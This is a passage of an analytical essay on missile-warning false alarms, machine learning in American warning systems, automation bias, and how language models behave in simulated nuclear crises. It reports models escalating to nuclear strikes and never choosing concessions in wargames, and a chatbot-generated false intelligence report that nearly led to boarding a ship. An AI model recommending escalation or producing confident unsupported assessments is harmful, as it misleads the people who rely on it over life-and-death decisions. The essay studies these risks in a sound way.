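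The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls on 9 November 1979. Gates blamed exercise tapes and the Arms Control Association blames software that simulated an attack, and both explanations fit that date. The hour of the calls would also fit 3 June 1980, when Odom monitored the threat assessment conference, which lasted from 2:49 to 2:57 a.m. in Washington. On either date, duty officers had reason to doubt the warning within minutes, so Brzezinski may have been preparing to recommend retaliation after they had stopped believing it. The story is secondhand, and Carter might have waited for confirmation anyway, but it shows how an adviser could receive the alarming number without the reasons to doubt it.

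The absence of a mistaken launch is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four threat assessment conferences had an independent 10 percent chance of ending in a launch. The chance that none did would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the risk had been one in a thousand each time, it would be about 99.6 percent. No launch is therefore the likely outcome under both assumptions, even though one risk is a hundred times the other.

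The historical record also has a survivorship bias. If a false warning had caused a full-scale nuclear war, probably no Senate committee would have investigated it and no historian would have found the documents. Anyone able to study the record will therefore find that every false warning ended without such a war, whether that outcome was almost certain or very lucky.

The surviving records are also incomplete. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and it became public only in the 1990s. Brown wanted to fix the American system "with a minimum of publicity". Such secrecy makes warning systems look safer than they were. But people retell the frightening cases far more often than the thousands of conferences in which nothing happened, which makes the systems look more dangerous.

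How close each false warning came to causing a launch is more informative than the fact that none led to war. Researchers could count the safeguards that still had to fail before a launch and ask whether a single cause could have disabled several at once. When a faulty chip caused false warnings in June 1980, the remaining safeguards included sensors that the chip could not affect. Too little information is public to make the same count for the Soviet alarm of 1983 or the Russian alarm of 1995.

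## Whether AI makes a missile warning easier to check

Machine learning could make the computer summaries that warning officers see more accurate. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked those summaries against satellite and radar data. If machine learning also processes that data, officers may have a better summary but no good way to check it.

### Programs in use and in preparation

Software links successive satellite detections into a track that might be a missile. According to Sodders's *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official article from late 2023, Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. To reduce false alarms, the Space Force paid for a program, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, that assesses dozens of features of each track, such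 as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and discarded no real event.

In January 2024, the defense news site C4ISRNET reported that the contractor, Northrop Grumman, planned to deliver the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of missile-warning satellites, in early 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected it to enter operational use in 2025. The Space Force does not seem to have announced whether that happened. In November 2026, Agahi still gave the software's 2024 status and qualified its benefits with "if successful".

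A different program did enter service. According to Space Operations Command, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new processing software in September 2025 for FORGE, a ground system that supports SBIRS and several planned groups of satellites. The developer, SciTec (2025), says the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every stage of processing. Space Systems Command, which bought the software, praised the improved processing in its announcement but did not mention AI. SciTec has a commercial reason to advertise AI, but it also built the software and knows what it contains. If its description is accurate, machine learning already helps to produce American missile warnings.

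SciTec mainly promises greater sensitivity, which would let the system detect fainter threats sooner. This may make it harder to reduce false tracks. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

The most ambitious plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals due in September 2026 from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which looks for commercial technology the Pentagon can use. It describes software that would combine radar and satellite data with live video and classified intelligence reports. The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts could go to an analyst who must act on them, to a person who can intervene but doesn't have to, or straight into an automated process.

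The request doesn't mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as missile defense, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. AI has a similar role in the plans for Golden Dome, the proposed American missile shield, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). But missile defense and nuclear warning use some of the same sensors, so software built for one could easily be used for the other.

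Much less is known about other countries. Saltini found in 2023 that all five recognized nuclear powers saw value in AI for detecting threats early, although their doctrines led them to integrate it differently. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues thought that Russia and China, like the United States, would probably explore nuclear uses of AI. Neither finding identifies a particular program in a Russian or Chinese warning center.

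### The expected gains

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) found that better warning was one of the benefits experts mentioned most often in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's interview study. The clearest example is the false-track program, which would save staff a lot of work. By Sodders's figures, only about five of the 6,500 events a month are real. Removing 80 percent of the false tracks would leave about 1,300 of them, or 240 for every real event.

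The program caught every real event in the trial, but there may have been too few to rule out a miss rate of a few percent. If the 100,000 tracks contained real events in the usual proportion, there were only about 83 of them. A program that missed 3.5 percent of real events would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 83. The developers may have included more real events than that, which would make the evidence stronger.

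It also matters whether the software hides tracks it classifies as false or shows them to operators. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that operators would never see some of them. Stengel said the software would mark a doubtful track but still show it to an operator. Hiding tracks saves more time, but operators can catch the software's mistakes only if they see the tracks.

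AI could also match a suspected launch's infrared signature against those of known missiles, an idea Agahi takes from NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A good match would help to rule out sunlight or a fire, but it would not show where the missile was going or why someone had launched it. The Soviet training missiles of March 1980, for example, would probably have matched very well because they were real missiles.

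Agahi also describes a third use, which is to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken sensor. But a monitor may detect only the kinds of failure its designers anticipated, and NORAD's monitoring program missed the failing chip in June 1980.

The false-track program would have done little about the best-documented American scares, since none of the four in 1979 and 1980 came from a false infrared track. A similar filter might have helped Petrov in 1983, but only if it had learned to recognize the kind of reflected sunlight that caused his false alarm.

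### Why most alarms could still be false

Nearly everything a warning system examines is harmless, so even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that:

- 100 ambiguous but harmless events occur each year;
- the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000;
- the system catches every attack and wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000.

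Over 1,000 years there would be 100,000 harmless events, and the system would flag 100 of them. It would also flag the one attack expected in that time. So 100 of its 101 alarms, about 99 percent, would be false. An officer with no other information should assume that any particular alarm is probably false.

If the builders trained and tested the system on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, 99.9 percent of its alarms in those tests would be correct, and it might display that figure as its confidence. In service, where attacks are far rarer, the same alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. Officers therefore cannot easily interpret a confidence score unless they know how common attacks were in the data behind it.

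The share of alarms that are real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, about half the alarms would be real. Warning crews already allow for this, but software that reads intelligence reports, as DIU plans, might also factor the crisis into its score. An officer who didn't know that could count the crisis twice, once through the score and once through their own judgment.

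### Unfamiliar events and deliberate deception

Developers have to rely on simulated attack data, and one expert Shaw and colleagues interviewed urged great care in developing and validating it. Simulations contain their developers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. A model trained only on massive strikes might dismiss a report of five missiles, as Petrov did, even if the missiles were real.

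Shaw and colleagues add that hypersonic missiles and drones could change how an attack appears on sensors. Stengel acknowledged that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data. Until they do, the software has to assess weapons that are missing from that data.

Harmless events can also be unfamiliar. A model trained only on data from midsummer and midwinter would have had no example of the equinox sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm. Machine learning systems can be wrong about such inputs and still give a high confidence score.

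Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the false warning of November 1979 for a real attack. Realistic simulated data is designed to look like an attack, so recognizing it requires information from outside that data. Lin is right if the false data replaces every input. But in 1979, software with direct access to the satellites and radars could have found that they contradicted the warning, as the officers did. It could not have done so if it received only the data behind NORAD's display.

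An enemy might also supply false data to hide an attack or fake one. Shaw and colleagues cite the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects that introducing false data into an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it. They suggest keeping cryptographic records of exactly which data was used to train a model. Such records would reveal later tampering but would not show that the original data was true. Hays wants independent teams to attack the systems in tests, and he warns that company secrets and excessive secrecy between government offices hinder such tests.

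DIU requires "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, may be the most useful of these because an officer can trace the data to a particular radar and ask whether that radar is working. Transparent reasoning is harder to provide if, as Lin argues, a model can offer only correlations, such as a track's resemblance to earlier missile tracks. The five-second limit also does not include the time an officer needs to check the reasoning.

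### Two sensors that share one processor

Shared software can weaken the protection that dual phenomenology gives. In another example with invented numbers, each of two sensors wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 1,000 harmless events. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same event once in a million events. If one program processes the data from both, and a fault in it makes both wrong once in 10,000 events, joint errors become about 100 times as likely, although each sensor alone is hardly less reliable.

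The table combines this with the earlier example of 100 harmless events a year and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of attack. It assumes that both sensors detect every real attack.

| Evidence required for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 years | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 10,000 years | 91% |
| Two sensors with a shared processing fault | About 100 years | 9% |

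Two sensors are still better than one, but the shared fault removes most of the benefit of adding the second. An officer who believed the sensors were independent would trust their agreement far too much.

Combining data can create this dependence even when nothing is broken. Suppose the software uses a satellite track to decide that a faint radar return is a missile. The radar then appears to confirm the satellite's report, but much of that confirmation came from the satellite. Hays has a related worry that hurried automation could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first warning.

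In the United States, FORGE will process data from several groups of missile warning satellites. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program. Agreement between two infrared satellites may therefore be weaker evidence of a launch than it once was. The radars still seem to offer a separate check, since the official announcements describe FORGE as a system for infrared data. DIU's software would combine the infrared and radar data. DIU's request asks companies to store data for later retrieval, but it does not ask for a display that would keep working without the new software.

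An officer with a few minutes to decide could do little with raw data, because infrared measurements need some processing before anyone can read them. A more realistic safeguard is to also process the data with simpler, separate software. Northrop's filter could have allowed for this, because Sodders says the Space Force would add it without disrupting the existing processing algorithms. Those algorithms can provide a separate check only if they stay in service and officers can see their results.

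Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote on a warning. Like the two independent systems that Depp and Scharre suggest, this would help less with a blind spot that all the models share.

### How to test for a net gain

A useful test would compare the whole warning process with and without the new software, instead of measuring the software's accuracy alone. Testers could first run the software alongside the existing system on live data, without letting anyone act on its output. Thousands of ordinary false tracks arrive each month, so testers would soon learn whether the software handles them better than the existing system does.

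The next stage would be timed exercises with trained crews. Some would contain realistic attacks, and others simulated attack data in a live channel, a failing sensor, an unfamiliar missile or a deliberate deception. Testers would record how often and how quickly crews reached the right judgment, and how often two supposedly separate sources were wrong together. They should also switch the software off partway through some exercises to see whether crews could still check a warning another way.

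The software would be a net gain if fewer false warnings reached senior officers, crews missed no more real attacks than before, and joint errors did not increase. If it reduced false warnings but led to more missed attacks, political leaders would have to decide how much added risk of a missed attack to accept in exchange for fewer false warnings. They should set that limit before they see the results.

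Testers cannot learn from live operation how often the rarest and most dangerous errors occur. If false alarms come at random, they would need about 30 years without one to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one every ten years. They must therefore rely heavily on simulation. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, says that limits on live testing make it essential to validate simulations rigorously. Testers have no real nuclear missile attack to compare the simulations with, so they can check parts, such as how a single missile looks to a satellite, but not the simulation of a whole attack.

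The office may struggle to do this work. It said the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapon systems against technologies such as AI (Bertuca, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, 2025). GAO found that cuts to the office have since raised the chance that weapons enter service with undocumented shortcomings, though it did not identify a case where this had happened (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

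DIU requires companies to document their models and data so that the government can evaluate them. But it doesn't require proof of improvement over existing systems or the ability to validate a model on representative cases, which it lists only as advantages in a bid. It also favors software that can retrain and deploy itself automatically. Retraining can fix old errors and introduce new ones, so a warning center would need to repeat at least part of the test before using each new version.

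## Whether people still judge for themselves when a machine advises

Officers who can check a machine's warning may still accept it without checking. Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt despite contradictory information. A warning officer would make this error by accepting a false alarm while the radar showed nothing. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as an officer might overlook a real launch that a filter had discarded.

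### The founding experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had the computer aid. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

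Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or about 65 percent. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still improved performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid was right on 88, so its users did hardly better than it would have done alone. They caught five or six of its 12 failures and made about five mistakes on events it had handled correctly. A command that judged a warning aid by its average accuracy could therefore adopt one that makes officers worse at catching the rare events it gets wrong, which matter most in nuclear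 warning.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. Apparently, people can stop checking a machine even when they know it is fallible.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit computer falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An inquiry into a false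 missile warning should therefore rely on records of what the screens displayed as well as what officers recall checking.

### Reliance and knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

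People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate amount and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while people who know more also know its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. It therefore measures all reliance on the AI, not just mistaken reliance. The low figure at the top also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Reliance also varied with skill at the task. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent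 of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

### Officers, cadets and too little trust

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Across all these trials, including those where the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

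Military education may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, and West Point students differ from other young people in more than their training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make too little trust a much bigger problem than too much. This figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include many cases where the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. The paper describes an analysis limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce only about 524 trials with any AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

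Too little trust in machines can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. A rule telling officers to distrust machines would not have helped.

The cadets followed far fewer wrong prompts than Skitka's students did. One likely reason is that the cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, while the students were busy with a joystick when they got the computer's instructions. A warning officer who first learns of an event from a machine's conclusion is closer to the students' position. The airplane tests also did not measure errors of omission, so we don't know whether the cadets would have done as well at avoiding those.

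The evidence on senior officers is more about their attitudes than their behavior. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about imaginary AI systems in a large war. They trusted AI more when it was very precise, left some control to humans and came under international regulation. They also trusted it more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. That preference makes sense if a mistaken strike is the main concern, but Shanahan expects AI used for intelligence to influence nuclear assessments unnoticed. As the airline pilots showed, people's stated standards of evidence may not predict what they do.

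### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented military case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Late on 22 March, an American Patriot air defense battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defense rules and that no single cause was to blame. One of several contributing factors was the failure of the Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal and marked the aircraft as friendly.

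Patriot batteries also shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot, and wrongly tracked another, which bombed the radar in response. They appear to have intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Two of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

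A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

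Training had made the problem worse. The Army had taught Patriot officers for 12 years to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Their screens showed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. So an operator who saw a missile icon had little other information with which to question it.

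The shootdowns had causes besides operators trusting a machine too much. Equipment that could have shown the computer was wrong failed, and the rules allowed the battery's operators to fire in self-defense. Horowitz and Kahn note that the Army had also made reliance on the automatic settings normal practice. The Tornado crew died partly because the battery's operators believed a missile was coming at them and that they had to fire before it arrived. A president who fears losing the silo missiles would face similar pressure, with a few more minutes to think.

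### The Chinese ship and the Minab school

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes CNN's account, which drew on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the military's usual reporting format. Officials discovered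 the error only after military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

Public reports don't establish how the error came to light. Schuler writes that officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, while according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. But Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's story does not explain the discovery. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a required check caught the error or someone happened to be suspicious. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying information from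 AI.

Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said publicly what the analyst checked. The description fits the later readers less well, because they may not have known that a machine was involved. They saw a report in the usual format and had no particular reason to doubt it. Training them to question AI would not have helped unless someone had told them AI produced the finding. The case strongly supports Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI in assessments.

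Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers were failing to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

The role of software in the Minab school strike is less clear. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and process targets. The school was one of 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day. Palantir, which makes the system, later changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Outdated data can also mislead people who work from a paper list, so the strike does not by itself demonstrate automation bias. But software that helps a military strike 1,000 targets in a day leaves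 people less time to notice an outdated entry.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the effect of accountability on pilots. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews later experiments on explanations and on "cognitive forcing". Cognitive forcing interrupts automatic acceptance of a machine's advice, for example by making people commit to a judgment before they see it.

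| Remedy | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on missing what the machine did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation bias | Fell by about a third | None |
| Telling people they must verify, or displaying "Verify" with each prompt | None that was statistically significant | None |
| Adding a second person | None | None |
| Making pilots accountable for their performance | None that was statistically significant | None that was statistically significant |
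| Explaining the machine's advice | Fell only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone | Not reported |
| Committing to a judgment first | Usually fell, with exceptions | Not reported |

In the studies that reported errors of omission, none of these remedies reduced them. Until someone finds training that does, this finding strengthens the case for letting warning crews see the tracks that a filter discards.

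Skitka's pairs made as many errors of each kind as students working alone, which supports the concern about two officers who read the same machine summary. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, which was probably distracting, but members of a real warning crew have other duties too.

Accountability seems to make people more careful only when they feel it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they were accountable. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A regulation that names a responsible officer may therefore change little unless the officer has the time and means to check.

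The finding on explanations suggests giving officers evidence they can check quickly. A model's written justification takes time to evaluate, and *AI Watchdog* notes that explanations can even make people more willing to accept wrong advice. A trained officer might be able to check the radar display directly in a few seconds.

Having people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's advice has the best record. But three measures meant to force people to think failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Another approach is to have people examine the assumptions behind an AI's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that this reduced overreliance in writing tasks without adding mental effort. Participants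 thought an exercise based on "what if" questions was more helpful, although it worked less well. A command should therefore test such measures by counting errors, not by asking officers which one they like.

There is less evidence on showing uncertainty. In the airplane experiments, the closest test varied the description of the adviser. Cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians of similar age. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description was useless as a guide, though Kahn and colleagues regard these results as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

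### Warning crews and heads of state

Warning crews differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make automation bias weaker or stronger. They have far more training than students, but the airline pilots were professionals and still shut down healthy engines. Crews also see many false alarms, whereas the computer aid in Skitka's experiment was usually right. This should make crews more skeptical, as Petrov was in 1983.

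Better software could reduce this skepticism. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If machine learning removes most false tracks, crews will see the system fail less often and may check it less. Checking will also be harder than it was for Skitka's students in the laboratory, who knew that their gauges were always right, because a real satellite or radar can also be wrong.

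A head of state's situation is even less like the experiments, because a president would probably hear a general or another adviser describe the warning rather than see the software's output. Horowitz and Kahn's results for human advisers are more relevant here. Even people with perfect practice scores changed their answer about 24 percent of the time when a well-trained human analyst advised them, compared with about 20 percent for a well-tested AI. The difference is small, and identifying airplanes is very different from deciding whether to launch, but the result suggests that a machine's error might be more persuasive when a trusted officer passes it on.

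The president also can't identify the missiles independently, so can't form an initial judgment to compare with the advice, but the warning crew might be able to. If officers recorded their own reading of the sensor data before seeing the software's assessment, the general could tell the president whether the two agreed. This would take some of the few minutes available, and researchers would need to test whether it helps.

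## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

If people tend to accept a machine's advice, it matters whether that advice leans toward nuclear use. Researchers have tested this in simulated crises where a language model plays a national leader or advises one. The results range from nuclear use in nearly every game to nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers. Much of that variation seems to come from how the researchers set up the test.

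### The studies of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common and that nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer.

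Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's decision. Telling a model about the players' backgrounds did not make it reproduce the differences among them.

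### Payne's tournament

The best-known study of newer models is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The 21 games had 329 turns in total and covered seven scenarios, ranging from a contest over minerals to fear of a first strike. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

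At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for the battlefield) in 95 percent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

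Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes escalated a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, but never de-escalated one. GPT-5.2 had actually chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals include them.

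The post also notes that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions. This is compatible with the 95 percent figure because an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10 percent chance of involving nuclear use, about 96 percent of games would include it. Even a 2 percent chance would lead to it in almost half the games. A model that seldom recommends a strike could therefore still be dangerous if leaders consult it repeatedly during a long crisis.

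Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost all four games against other models. When games had a stated turn limit, it used these weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

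These deadlines removed the chance to recover later but did not reduce the model's time to process each turn, so they resemble a president's fear of losing the silo missiles more than a shortage of minutes to think. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, players were told that failing to act first meant "certain destruction", and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The contest over minerals is better evidence that deadlines had an effect, because neither state's survival was at stake and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games.

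### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring favored escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models did not see these formulas, but they could see territory change hands.

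No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". The rules may explain this, since a player who conceded while the other side pressed on would lose territory. The assigned roles may also have influenced the models' behavior. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" partly because it wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability, but the instructions for one of the leaders described him as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would advise a real government.

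League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result from Payne's in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing each feature separately.

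Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data instead. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts are rarely published. The two explanations are compatible, since the training data may supply the escalatory moves and an instruction to win may prompt the model to use them. But if the training data alone were enough to cause escalation, League and Dawson's first two versions should probably have escalated as well.

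### Models asked for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a state should do, which is closer to the role of an adviser. Its 76 crisis scenarios offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, at rates from 8 to 22 percent. Threats are also risky, since opponents in Payne's games de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

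Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose enemy could not retaliate. The rules guaranteed that a launch would win. Several models launched almost every time, even when their side was already winning. When prompted in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of the runs in which its side was losing and in none of the others.

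GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Leader, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser, launching guarantees victory | 100% of answers in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser, 76 varied crises | Under 2% of answers |

So no single number can describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to choose nuclear use. To learn how its own system would behave, a government would have to test it with the instructions and documents its staff actually use.

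### Wording, language and chance

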